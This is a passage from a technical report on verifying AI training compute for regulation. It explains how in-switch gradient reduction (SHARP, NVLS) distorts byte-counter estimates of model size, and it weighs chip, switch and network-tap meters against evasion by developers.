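These counters were already in version 1.19.0, released in November 2024, and are still in Nvidia's manual for version 1.24.2, generated in February 2026. No public test seems to have compared them with an all-reduce of known size. Nvidia's documentation for NMX Telemetry ties the reduction counters to NVLink 5, so H100 and H20 servers, which use the previous version of NVLink, may not offer them.

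According to Nvidia's *Prometheus Metrics Endpoint*, one of the ways to read NMX Telemetry returns only the latest sample, so an operator who wants a history has to store the readings elsewhere. If the counters are running totals, the next reading after a missed sample would still include its bytes, but the operator wouldn't know exactly when the traffic occurred. If each sample covers only the time since the last one, the bytes in a missed sample would be lost.

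### Counters compared

In the table below, "with a factor" means that an inspector can work out the payload only after learning which method the job used. The entries for NVLink 5 reduction counters are reliable only if the interpretation of their names above is correct.

| Source of the reading | Bytes | Kind of operation | Group size | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink counters on a GPU | Yes | Only a hint, if sent and received bytes differ | No | With a factor |
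| NVSwitch port counters | Yes | Only a hint, if sent and received bytes differ | Only a hint, from ports with similar readings | With a factor |
| InfiniBand port counters, on a card or switch | Yes | Only a hint, if sent and received bytes differ | No | With a factor |
| SHARP counters for each aggregation node | No, packets only | Shows only that SHARP is active | No | No |
| SHARP counters for each port | Contents not listed | Shows only that streaming aggregation is active | Possibly, from the number of active ports | Unclear |
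| SHARP job manager | No | Shows only which mode jobs requested | Roughly, in network cards | No |
| NVLink 5 reduction counters | Probably | Partly, by separating reads from writes | Probably, within one level of switches | Probably |
| Bus bandwidth from NCCL's benchmark | No, a calculated rate | Known, because the user chooses it | Known, because the user chooses it | Known, because the user chooses it |

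## Correcting a byte count for offloaded reduction

An inspector who knows how a group of accelerators combined its data can recover the payload with one division:

S = B/k

B is the number of bytes that one accelerator sent or received in the operation, and k is the traffic factor for that direction. These are the factors for the three main methods:

| Operation | Ring, each direction | SHARP, sent | SHARP, received | NVLS, sent | NVLS, received |
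|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 2(N−1)/N | 1 | 1 | (N+1)/N | (N+1)/N |
| Reduce-scatter | (N−1)/N | (N−1)/N to 1 | 1/N | 1 | 1/N |
| All-gather | (N−1)/N | 1/N | (N−1)/N to 1 | 1/N | 1 |

With SHARP, N is the number of hosts or network cards in the group, and S is the size of the array each one contributes. Where the table gives a range, the value depends on whether a host's own slice crosses its link. Khalilov, Nudelman and colleagues (2024), in *Network-Offloaded Bandwidth-Optimal Broadcast and Allgather for Distributed AI*, get the lower values for a SHARP reduce-scatter paired with a multicast all-gather. On 188 machines, their all-gather halved the traffic. This matches the table almost exactly, since each machine sends and receives a total of 1.99S in a ring and S with multicast. Stephan, Puscasu and colleagues (2026), in *INC-MoE*, get the same values for a Huawei design in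 which the switch doesn't return a sender's data to it.

If the reading includes packet headers, the inspector should first divide it by 1 + h, where h is the ratio of header bytes to data bytes. With 16 bytes of header for every 128 bytes of data, h is 0.125. For eight accelerators, the all-reduce factors for NVLS and SHARP differ by the same amount.

### The error from assuming the wrong method

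If an inspector assumes the wrong method, the estimated payload is the true payload multiplied by the actual method's factor and divided by the assumed method's factor. An inspector who mistakes an NVLS all-reduce for a ring all-reduce, for example, estimates the payload at (N+1)/(2(N−1)) of its true size.

| Group size N | NVLS taken for ring | SHARP taken for ring | Ring taken for NVLS | Ring taken for SHARP |
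|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 67% | 120% | 150% |
| 8 | 64% | 57% | 156% | 175% |
| 16 | 57% | 53% | 176% | 188% |
| 72 | 51% | 51% | 195% | 197% |

The error can be much larger for half an all-reduce. For example, the payload estimated from the bytes sent in an all-gather is 1/(N−1) of the true payload for N GPUs, which is the sevenfold underestimate described earlier. The payload estimated from the bytes received with NVLS would be N/(N−1) of the true payload, or 114% with eight GPUs.

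### Two runs with the same byte count

Suppose eight GPUs train a 70-billion-parameter model with plain data parallelism, using two bytes per value and a ring. The payload is 140 GB, so each GPU sends and receives 140 × 1.75 = 245 GB per update. Another eight GPUs train a model with about 109 billion parameters, using NVLS instead of a ring. Their payload is 217.8 GB, so each GPU also sends and receives 217.8 × 1.125 = 245 GB per update.

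A byte counter on any of these 16 GPUs would show as many bytes sent as received. The time between updates wouldn't distinguish a ring from in-switch reduction either, because it depends on how much text the developer processes per update. With 72 GPUs in each group, a model trained with in-switch reduction would need 136 billion parameters to match the byte count of a 70-billion-parameter model trained with a ring.

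The difference could decide which rules apply. Regulators usually set thresholds in total computation, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. If both models trained on 16 trillion tokens, the smaller would need 6.7 × 10^24 operations and the larger just over 10^25, the level at which the EU AI Act requires safety evaluations. Eight GPUs could not do this much work in a reasonable time, but a developer could spread each of eight copies of the model over many GPUs. Every GPU would then synchronise its share of the gradients in a group of eight, so the same ambiguity would remain.

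### Assuming full offload

The simplest correction for an all-reduce requires neither the method nor the group size. The inspector assumes the smallest possible factor, 1, and gets an upper limit on the payload:

S ≤ B

Without compression, each accelerator must send and receive data for every position in the array, whatever the reduction method, because each result combines values from all the accelerators. A reading of 245 GB therefore means a payload of at most 245 GB, or 122.5 billion parameters at two bytes each. The factors for ring, SHARP and NVLS are all below 2, so if the job used one of them, the model also has more than 61 billion parameters. Both runs in the example fall within this range.

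In sharded training, the inspector has to use the direction in which a switch can't save anything. For an all-gather, that is the incoming direction, as *Exploiting Multicast for Accelerating Collective Communication* (2026) and *ForestColl* (2024) both show, so the limit is

S ≤ received bytes × N/(N−1).

With eight GPUs and a 140 GB payload, a ring delivers 122.5 GB to each GPU, and the formula correctly gives 140 GB. NVLS delivers 140 GB to each GPU, so the formula gives 160 GB, which is 14% too high. For a reduce-scatter, the inspector would use sent bytes instead of received bytes. An inspector who doesn't know N can safely double the reading, since N/(N−1) is never more than 2.

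Headers, resent packets and unrelated traffic can only raise these limits, so they don't cause an underestimate. The main weakness is false alarms, because the limit for an all-reduce is nearly twice the true payload for a large ring. A regulator who treated it as an estimate would accuse many developers who had stayed within the rules. The limit also applies to bytes rather than parameters, so a developer who compresses gradients could train a larger model than the inspector calculates.

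### Comparing sent and received bytes

A counter that separates the two directions can reveal NVLS in sharded training. Suppose each update takes g all-gathers and one reduce-scatter, all with payload S. With NVLS, each GPU sends S(1 + g/N) and receives S(g + 1/N), so the ratio of sent to received bytes is

r = (N + g)/(gN + 1).

With eight GPUs and the usual two all-gathers, the ratio r of bytes sent to bytes received is 10/17, or 0.59. With a ring, r would be 1. For a 70-billion-parameter model, each GPU would send 175 GB and receive 297.5 GB, and the inspector would divide the received bytes by 2 + 1/8 to get the payload of 140 GB.

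If the inspector knows g, the ratio also gives the group size:

N = (g − r)/(gr − 1)

A 5% error in the measured ratio makes a group of eight appear to have about six or twelve members, but it changes the calculated payload by only about 2%, because 1/N is small compared with g.

Other traffic on the same link distorts the ratio more seriously. If each GPU also sends and receives 185.2 GB of tokens for experts on other GPUs, as in the earlier mixture-of-experts example, r rises to 0.75 and the formula gives a group of 2.5 GPUs. Subtracting works better than dividing here, because balanced traffic cancels out:

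S = (received − sent)/((g − 1)(1 − 1/N))

The GPU now receives 482.7 GB and sends 360.2 GB. The difference is 122.5 GB, and dividing it by 7/8 gives 140 GB again. This method fails if the other traffic is also unbalanced, as when a network card carries training data from storage. If only some of the operations use NVLS, the difference covers only those.

A plain all-reduce produces no imbalance with any of the three methods, so the comparison can't distinguish the 70-billion and 109-billion runs. The comparison also fails for sharded training with one all-gather per update, because r is then exactly 1. A developer can arrange this by keeping the gathered parameters in memory between the forward and backward passes, which uses more memory but also reduces traffic.

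### Recording the method

With a list of operations, their methods and their payloads, the inspector can calculate what the counter should show:

B = k₁S₁ + k₂S₂ + …

The list has to cover individual operations because one job can mix methods. In *Demystifying NVSHMEM*'s tests between servers, NCCL with NVLS enabled used NVLS Tree for messages of at least 4 MiB and an ordinary tree for smaller ones. If eight GPUs moved 90% of their payload with NVLS and 10% with a ring, the average factor would be 0.9 × 1.125 + 0.1 × 1.75 = 1.19.

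Nvidia already offers software that keeps most of this record. Nvidia's *Enhancing Communication Observability of AI Workloads with NCCL Inspector* describes a plugin that logs each operation's type, group size, message size and duration. According to Nvidia's *Real-Time Performance Monitoring and Faster Debugging with NCCL Inspector and Prometheus*, a newer version can stream live figures to a dashboard, labelled by job, group size and message size.

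In one of Nvidia's sample records, eight GPUs complete an all-reduce of 17.2 GB in 62 milliseconds. Each GPU would send 30.1 GB with a ring and 19.3 GB with NVLS, so a link counter would show which of the two NCCL had used. To finish in that time, a ring would need 485 GB/s per GPU in each direction. If the sample came from an H100 server, whose GPUs have 450 GB/s in each direction, NCCL can't have used a ring.

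Another log sample lists a message size of 2.1 GB for a reduce-scatter on eight GPUs, but the bandwidth in the same record is right only if the full array was eight times as large. The 2.1 GB is evidently the size of one finished slice. An inspector who used this figure as S would underestimate the payload by a factor of eight, a far bigger mistake than confusing NVLS with a ring.

The log can also be incomplete. *Where Did My NCCL Calls Go?* (Laso, Salimi Beni et al., 2026) reports that Inspector recorded only 65% of all-reduces in a benchmark on eight GPUs and sometimes missed every call from a process. If the missing calls were typical, the total payload would be 35% too low, almost the same error as mistaking NVLS for a ring. Inspector writes to disk at intervals, and new entries can overwrite old ones before they are saved. In a real training run on 16 GPUs, it recorded all 18,960 all-reduces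 but only 31% of the 16 all-gathers, a sample so small that it is weak evidence about sharded training. The team's own tool, ncclsee, recorded every call in both tests and also logs the method.

A complete record doesn't help if the developer falsifies it. The developer of the 109-billion-parameter model could declare that it used a ring and that the model has 70 billion parameters, and the declaration would match the link counter. The inspector must therefore be able to trust the entry for the method or check it by other means. Software that uses NVSwitch without going through NCCL would not appear in the log.

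### Tallying reductions and multicasts separately

Hardware that counted the switch's reductions and multicasts apart from other traffic would remove the need for a declared method. The reduction counters in NVLink 5 may already do this in the switch. For a single GPU in an NVLS all-reduce, the calculation would be:

S = reduction bytes sent

N = reduction bytes sent / reduction bytes received

In the 109-billion-parameter run, each GPU would send 217.8 GB for reductions and receive 27.2 GB of sums, a ratio of 8. The 217.8 GB is the payload, which corresponds to 109 billion parameters. The GPU would send its remaining 27.2 GB as multicasts. In the ring run, both special tallies would be zero, and the inspector would divide the 245 GB of ordinary traffic by 1.75. The same approach also works for a job that mixes the two methods, because each kind of traffic has its own tally.

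A GPU may have trouble keeping such a tally. Jiang and colleagues say its memory answers a reduction request from the switch like any other read. The GPU could then count only the operations it starts itself, which are the sums it fetches and the multicasts it sends. Each of those comes to S/N, which the inspector could multiply by N to get the payload if the developer disclosed N. With no other traffic on the link, subtracting the 27.2 GB of multicasts from the 245 GB sent would also give the payload.

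These formulas assume that GPUs share the work equally. In the forum test on four H20s, applying them to the tallies of the GPU that fetched every sum would give a group size of one. Adding up all the GPUs' tallies before dividing corrects this error. Resent packets would still inflate the calculated payload unless the hardware counted only completed transfers.

A reduction tally also doesn't show what kind of data the switch is adding. Stephan and colleagues point out that vLLM can use an all-gather to send tokens to experts and a reduce-scatter to combine the results. Every accelerator then gets every token, including ones it doesn't need. With 64 experts, eight per token and four accelerators, this transfers only about 9% more data than sending each token only to the accelerators that need it. So some expert traffic could pass through a switch's adder after all, and if a training job used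 the same method, a tally would count that traffic together with the gradients.

### Counting payload instead of link bytes

A meter could instead record S, the size of the array in each operation, regardless of how the data travels. It would show 140 GB per update for the 70-billion-parameter run and 217.8 GB for the other. Headers, resent packets and the group size would no longer affect the reading.

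NCCL Inspector does roughly this in software. A hardware version would be easiest in systems where an accelerator gives the switch a description of the whole operation, as in the more advanced form of UALink, because that description has to include the length of the array. With NVLS, the switch handles many small reads and writes, and the hardware would have to add up their sizes.

A payload meter still needs to record the type of operation. If a developer runs an all-reduce as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, the meter counts the same 140 GB twice. A sharded training step with two all-gathers would add 420 GB to the count. The inspector should therefore count only gradient reduce-scatters.

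Evasion is the more serious problem. GPUs can carry out a ring all-reduce using ordinary writes to each other's memory, and a meter that counts only all-reduces would record nothing. The inspector would also have to keep the link counter and ask about any bytes that the recorded operations don't explain, which in the ring run would be all 245 GB.

### Bandwidth caps between groups of chips

Some proposals would limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data, so that the chips can run finished models together but can't train one efficiently. The traffic factor affects how strict such a limit is.

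Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, work through an example with pods of 128 H100s that have fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. By their calculation, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 812 GB of gradients. A training step takes 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive 131 GB/s. Running the model takes only about 85 KB/s per pod, since text is much smaller than gradients. They then assume that developers could cut training traffic by a factor of 10,000, to 13.1 MB/s, and suggest a cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction to slow training about a hundredfold.

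This calculation uses a factor of 1 because it assumes that each pod sends its gradients once and receives the result once. Scher and Thiergart note that a ring would need a larger factor. Their cap therefore already accounts for switches that add the gradients.

A regulator who based the cap on ring traffic would set it too high if something between the pods did the adding. With N pods, the ring factor is 2(N−1)/N, so a cap meant to slow training by a factor of 100 would slow it by only 50N/(N−1). That is 57 with eight pods and close to 50 with many, though with two pods there is no difference. If the pods used NVLS instead, the same cap would slow training by a factor of 64 with eight pods.

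The regulator can't avoid this by banning switches that add gradients. Scher and Thiergart assume that an evader has an unmonitored server outside the capped pods, and such a server could collect the gradients, add them and send back the result. A cap should be based on a factor of 1 whatever switches the data centre has. It should also apply to each direction separately, because multicast reduces an all-gather's traffic mostly in one direction.

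How much a twofold error matters depends on how tight the cap is. Rahman simulated the cheapest way to reach 10^25 operations in up to two years by spreading the work over many small sites, each with the computing power of at most 16 H100s:

| Bandwidth per site | Hardware cost |
|---|---|
| 10 Mb/s | $2.79 billion |
| 30 Mb/s | $118.6 million |
| 100 Mb/s | $30.7 million |
| 300 Mb/s | $18.6 million |
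| 1 Gb/s | $12.9 million |

Tripling the bandwidth from 10 to 30 Mb/s cuts the cost of evasion by 96%, while tripling it from 100 to 300 Mb/s cuts it by 39%. Mistakenly doubling a very tight cap could therefore make evasion far cheaper, but the same mistake would matter much less at ordinary internet speeds. The simulation extrapolates well beyond published experiments, so the exact costs are uncertain. Rahman doubts that caps on internet connections would work at all, because fast broadband costs little compared with the chips and regulators can't audit every customer.

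Among other criteria, a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), treats chips as one cluster if the connections between their servers exceed 25 Gb/s in total. A site that could use that speed in each direction could exchange the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model in 45 seconds with an adding switch and in about 90 seconds with a large ring. With the 150-fold compression that Rahman assumes, the times would be 0.3 and 0.6 seconds. Neither delay is much of an obstacle. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, judges that the limit does little to constrain an evader except at the smallest sites.

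A limit on the number of connected chips wouldn't depend on the traffic factor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests enforcing such a limit through encrypted connections between components.

### A factor of two among larger unknowns

The number format can matter more than the method. A 140 GB payload holds 35 billion parameters at 32 bits, 70 billion at 16 bits, 140 billion at 8 bits and 280 billion at 4 bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) covers part of this range, simulating training across data centres that exchange either 16-bit or 4-bit values.

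The number of updates matters just as much if the inspector has only a running total. A total of 24.5 TB per GPU in a ring of eight could come from 100 updates of a 70-billion-parameter model or 1,000 updates of a 7-billion-parameter model. With frequent readings, the inspector could count the updates as separate bursts of traffic, but a daily total would not show them.

Developers who train across distant sites can also let each site take many steps before exchanging results. In Rahman's cheapest configurations for different bandwidths, sites take between 2 and 61 steps between exchanges. At 100 Mb/s they take 19, which with 150-fold compression cuts traffic by a factor of about 2,850 compared with exchanging full gradients at every step. An inspector who overlooked this would make a much larger error than one who confused a ring with a switch.

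For an ordinary training run inside one data centre, the inspector may know the number format and be able to count the updates. The reduction method could then be the largest remaining uncertainty, and averaging over more GPUs or updates wouldn't reduce it. Legal thresholds are often a factor of ten apart, such as 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53, so most runs would still be classified correctly. But an inspector who mistook NVLS for a ring in groups of eight would place any run between 10^25 and 1.56 × 10^25 operations below the EU's threshold.

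## Whether to meter at the chip, in the switch, or at both

A byte counter on an accelerator doesn't record the reduction method. But software has to tell a switch which arrays to add, so an inspector might be able to identify the method from information in the network, or by comparing readings from the accelerator and the switch.

### The case for the chip

The argument for putting the meter on the accelerator has three steps:

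1. All the data an accelerator exchanges with other accelerators passes through its own ports.
2. Accelerators are what governments want to control.
3. A meter on every accelerator would therefore cover a training run on any network, with or without switches.

The claim about ports holds for rings, SHARP and NVLS, as long as the meter covers every type of port, which on an H100 means NVLink and PCIe.

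There are also good reasons to focus on the accelerator. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because the chips have a narrow supply chain and partly because distributed training may let many data centres act as one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules for them would affect few other products.

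A chip's meter measures only that chip's traffic, but most rules apply to training runs, which use many chips. Suppose the meter on a GPU in a group of eight shows that it sent 1.125 GB in an all-reduce and received the same amount. The payload was 1 GB if NVSwitch did the adding, but only 0.64 GB if the GPUs used a ring. The inspector could assume full offload, as in the previous section, but still wouldn't know how many GPUs took part. A list of the chip's direct partners wouldn't show the number either, because each member of a ring has two neighbours whether the ring has eight members or 1,024.

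A better approach is to count arithmetic instead of bytes. The on-chip compute meters that Ansari reviews would count a chip's floating-point operations, and moving the additions into a switch hardly changes that count. In a ring of eight GPUs, each GPU does less than one addition per parameter for each update, while training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. If a GPU processes just 1,000 tokens per update, moving the additions into a switch lowers its count by about 0.015%.

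An operation counter would therefore make the traffic factor irrelevant. But a run's computation is the sum over all its chips, so the inspector would still have to know which chips took part.

### The case for the switch

The argument for the switch starts from that gap:

1. A switch can add up arrays only for a group that software has configured in advance.
2. The configuration identifies the group's members, which the chips' byte counters don't.
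3. The network is therefore the place to find out who took part and whether a switch did the adding.

Both of Nvidia's systems work this way. SHARP forms a group within a tree, and NVLS needs a multicast group. In a ring, the switches only forward messages, so the network needs no such group and may have no record of one. When the record is missing, the ring factor is a reasonable choice, and it varies little in groups of eight or more.

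A configured group shows only that a switch could have done the adding. NCCL can set up NVLS and still use another method for small messages, so the inspector would also need a count of the reductions the switch performed.

Another objection is that the operator runs the management software that holds the record. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* says this software is probably the easiest place to monitor a friendly company, but doubts that a regulator could require it and secure it against tampering. The paper leaves open whether the software, the switches or the chips should do the monitoring.

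An inspector could try to get the information from the switch hardware instead, but the same paper points out that switches and network cards receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. In an eight-GPU server or a 72-GPU rack, a single layer of NVSwitch chips joins all the GPUs, so the switch hardware could in principle still count every member. But in SHARP's 64-host test system, each lower switch connected to 16 hosts and the upper switch connected to the four lower switches, so an inspector would have to combine readings from several switches to count all 64 hosts.

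A single group also includes only some of the GPUs in a training run. In the earlier example of 128 GPUs, each GPU belongs to a group of eight inside its server and to a group of 16 that spans the servers. An inspector could link groups that share a member, which would combine the 16 server groups and eight cross-server groups into a single cluster of 128. But if the operator leaves SHARP off, which is the default, the switches record only the server groups, and the inspector would find 16 apparently separate groups of eight.

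Some accelerators connect to each other without switches, and many clusters mix equipment from several vendors, each with its own management tools. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* questions whether anyone could adapt these tools to enforce limits across every combination of equipment. The problem is smaller for NVLink, because Nvidia makes both the GPUs and the switches, but then the inspector depends on one company for both.

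### Checking one meter against the other

The case for using both meters is that they can correct each other:

1. Data that leaves an accelerator on a link arrives at the switch on the other end, so the two byte counts should match.
2. A switch can also record which bytes belonged to a reduction or a multicast, and for how many members.
3. A mistake in one reading should therefore show up as a disagreement with the other.

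Suppose eight GPUs use NVLS for an all-reduce with a 1 GB payload. Each GPU reports 1.125 GB in each direction. A switch that kept separate tallies should record the following:

| | Into the switch | Out of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction | 8 GB | 1 GB |
| Multicast | 1 GB | 8 GB |
| Total at the switch | 9 GB | 9 GB |
| Total reported by the GPUs (8 × 1.125 GB) | 9 GB | 9 GB |

If the inspector's list leaves out one GPU, the other seven GPUs' counters total 7.875 GB in each direction, while the switch's counters still total 9 GB. The 1.125 GB gap equals one GPU's traffic. The reduction tallies also give a ratio of 8 to 1, so the group had eight members. The inspector can find the missing GPU by comparing each chip's counter with that of its switch port, because one active port will have no matching chip report.

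If the group really had only seven members, each GPU would report 1.143 GB, and the switch would record 7 GB into the reduction and 1 GB out. The GPU and switch totals would both be 8 GB, and the switch's input-to-output ratio would correctly give seven members.

A wrong assumption about the method is harder to catch. Each of these operations on eight GPUs produces a reading of 1.125 GB per GPU:

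| Method | Payload | Total at the switch, each direction | Reduction, in and out | Multicast, in and out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.64 GB | 9 GB | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| NVLS | 1 GB | 9 GB | 8 GB and 1 GB | 1 GB and 8 GB |
| Switch sends the sum straight to every GPU | 1.125 GB | 9 GB | 9 GB and 0 | 0 and 9 GB |

An inspector who mistook the NVLS run for a ring would estimate a payload of 0.64 GB, and the byte counts from the chips and the switch would still match. Only the separate tallies would reveal the mistake, because a ring would have left them at zero. A second meter that only totals the bytes at each port can therefore reveal a missing chip but not a wrong traffic factor. The reduction counters in NVLink 5 may provide the separate tallies, if they count what their names suggest.

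The check can also raise false alarms. Suppose the switch counts packet headers and the GPUs don't. With 16 bytes of header for every 128 bytes of data, the switch would report 10.125 GB against the GPUs' 9 GB, the same gap that one unlisted GPU would cause. The ratio of the reduction tallies would still be 8 to 1, so the inspector could conclude that no GPU was unlisted.

The two meters must also cover the same period. A job that updates its model every six seconds completes ten updates a minute, so if one meter's minute includes an extra update, the two readings differ by 10%. Over a day, with 14,400 updates, one extra update wouldn't matter.

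In larger groups, the inspector has to compare individual ports. One missing GPU accounts for 12.5% of the traffic in a group of eight but only 1.4% in a group of 72, which is hard to distinguish from headers and retransmitted packets.

On InfiniBand, a SHARP switch's packet count alone doesn't give the size of the array, because the count also depends on how many hosts are below the switch. A single host's network card would provide the missing information. In the earlier example of 17 million packets, the card would have sent about one million packets if the switch had 16 hosts below it and 3.4 million if it had four.

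The main objection to comparing the two readings is that they may not be independent. One operator often controls the software behind both meters and may misreport both readings. Even then, the comparison can catch honest mistakes, such as a lost log, an incomplete list of GPUs or a wrong assumption about which method NCCL used. Those may be the most common errors when a regulator is dealing with cooperative companies.

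### What the published proposals would monitor

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the chip and the network as separate layers of verification that can back each other up. Baker and colleagues expect features on the chip to give the clearest view of its work, but insecure chips might need replacing. Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, could work with existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. The other layers are sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

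In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) make the proposal closest to a plain byte meter. They installed monitoring software on two servers with two A100 GPUs each and tried to tell training from inference (the use of a finished model). In their main comparison, training moved about 2 to 3 GB/s between the servers, while text inference averaged around 10 kB/s. They suggest a limit of 1 MB/s for this small system. A training method that exchanged results only every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s still stood out.

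Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't discuss reduction in switches, and their servers had no NVLink, NVSwitch or InfiniBand. Reduction in switches would make little difference to their test. If switches halved the traffic of ordinary training, it would still be about 1,000 times the limit, and the bursts would be at least 75 times. How much switches cut traffic matters much more for estimating the size of a run than for detecting one.

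**Limits on connections.** *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes two ways to restrict how many chips work together. The first, a "fixed set", is a pod with slow external links, like the 128-chip pods described earlier. Reduction inside switches doesn't weaken a fixed set if the limit on the speed of those links assumes a factor of 1.

The other approach is an adjustable cap, in which each chip checks the identity of other chips before exchanging data with them. The paper suggests enforcing it by encrypting everything that leaves a chip and controlling who gets the keys. This conflicts with reduction in the network, because switches have to decrypt arrays before adding them. Either the regulator would have to give keys to the switches, which would add more devices to secure, or the operator would have to give up reduction in the switches. On eight GPUs, going back from NVLS to a ring would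 raise traffic by 56%. The paper's section on connections between chips doesn't discuss this conflict.

The most detailed plan for taps inside the data centre is in Cankaya's 2026 research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Optical splitters would divert some of the light from every fibre between large groups of servers, and a selector would pick one link at a time at random. An inspector could later check the captured data by repeating part of the declared training run.

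Switches that add gradients, which the note doesn't mention, would change what a sample contains. With SHARP, the link from a host to its switch carries only that host's gradients, while the link above the switch carries the sum of the gradients from all the hosts below it. In the 64-host example, an inspector would have to repeat the work of 16 hosts to reproduce a sample from the upper link. The inspector would also have to add the results in the same order as the switch, because rounding makes floating-point sums depend on the order. Rings also combine gradients from different hosts, so the inspector would need to know the reduction method in either case.

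Cankaya also suggests labelling each transfer with details such as its job, layer and training step. These labels would have to travel separately from the array, because a switch would add up any labels inside it along with the data, turning 16 copies of job number 7 into 112.

NVLink runs over copper inside a rack, so an optical splitter won't work there. One option is to modify NVSwitch so that it copies some of its traffic to a monitoring port. Cankaya expects this to add no delay and little chip area, but it would require Nvidia's cooperation. In the eight-GPU example, the copying circuit would capture 8 GB of gradients if it came before the adder and 1 GB of sums if it came after. Another option is to put a signal-boosting chip on each copper link and copy the data there, which would add about 60 nanoseconds or more at each hop. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year to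 reach manufacturing.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring only the connections between a data centre and the outside world. A gateway hashes all traffic in both directions and sends the inspector only the hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the contents. The developer keeps the original data and must produce any part the inspector later requests. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic there was.

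Reduction in switches doesn't affect this design when a training run stays inside one data centre, because the gradients never reach the gateway. The main text doesn't discuss such reduction. The gateway also can't measure the run, since an all-reduce inside the building adds no traffic to the outside link, whether its payload is 1 GB or 140 GB. The design instead aims to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues regard taps inside the data centre as an extra defence and leave them to later work.

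*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* places a similar device around isolated groups of chips and records fingerprints of their encrypted traffic. If a training run spanned several of these groups, a switch between them would need the keys to add gradients, as with the adjustable cap.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* bases the monitored boundary on the work inside it. The boundary could enclose a few hundred chips for inference, but for training it would have to enclose up to the whole cluster, unless taps captured the all-reduce traffic. The paper also argues that totals, such as the amount of computation in a training run, are too coarse to catch secret development. If that is right, even a perfectly corrected byte count could support only simple rules about size, like current compute thresholds, and a treaty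 on how countries may use AI would need more.

### Cost, confidentiality and trust

| Place | Cost and readiness | What the inspector learns | Effect of reduction in switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing byte counters on chips or servers | Weeks of engineering | Traffic volume | Large for estimating size, small for detecting training |
| Secure operation counters on chips | Years of development | Amount of computation | Almost none |
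| Tallies and group records in switches | Partly available from Nvidia | Volume, method and group members | These meters record it |
| Taps inside the data centre | About 0.2 to 1.5% of the data centre's cost | Fingerprints or samples of the data | Changes what a sample contains |
| Taps on the outside link | About 0.01% of the data centre's cost | Fingerprints of incoming and outgoing data | None for a run inside one data centre |

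Cankaya puts the cost of xAI's Colossus 1, with 200,000 GPUs, at about $9.3 billion. Taps on its internal network would cost roughly $19 million to $140 million, or about 0.2% to 1.5% of that total. The hardware for the outside link would cost $885,000, even with 100 times the traffic that Cankaya expects from answering users. These estimates leave out the physical security needed to stop data from bypassing the taps.

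Secure meters on chips would add little to each chip but take much longer to put in place. Ansari describes one design that would take up less than 1% of an H100. Ansari also cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips had the feature. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version of a separate security processor. They think engineers could design and test it in under two years and then attach it to existing chips.

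Byte counts are fairly private because they contain none of the data being sent. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this as an advantage but acknowledge that traffic reports could reveal something about the models. A corrected byte count gives the approximate number of parameters, which a company may want to keep secret, and group records would show how the developer divides up the work. Reading both meters therefore makes the inspector's estimate more accurate, but it also means a leak would do the developer more harm.

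One solution is to keep the readings on site. *A System Overview* describes an isolated computer inside the data centre that examines the confidential records and releases only a result that both sides have agreed on in advance. The same computer could compare the chip and switch readings and report only whether a run exceeded the legal threshold.

How independent the meters must be depends on who is checking whom. Ansari suggests adapting existing chip counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies are likely to cooperate, and using sealed processors where more assurance is needed. If the companies cooperate, including the existing switch readings would add little burden and could resolve much of the uncertainty about the method.

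Rival countries would have a harder time, since each may distrust a counter designed by the other's companies. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya suggests instead that each side use its own equipment and check the other's, with optical splitters giving both the same signal.

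This could provide an independent second meter for fibre links between servers, but not for NVLink's copper connections. In the 128-GPU example, NVLink carries about 90% of the bytes. Nvidia supplies both the chip's counter and the switch's counter for NVLink.
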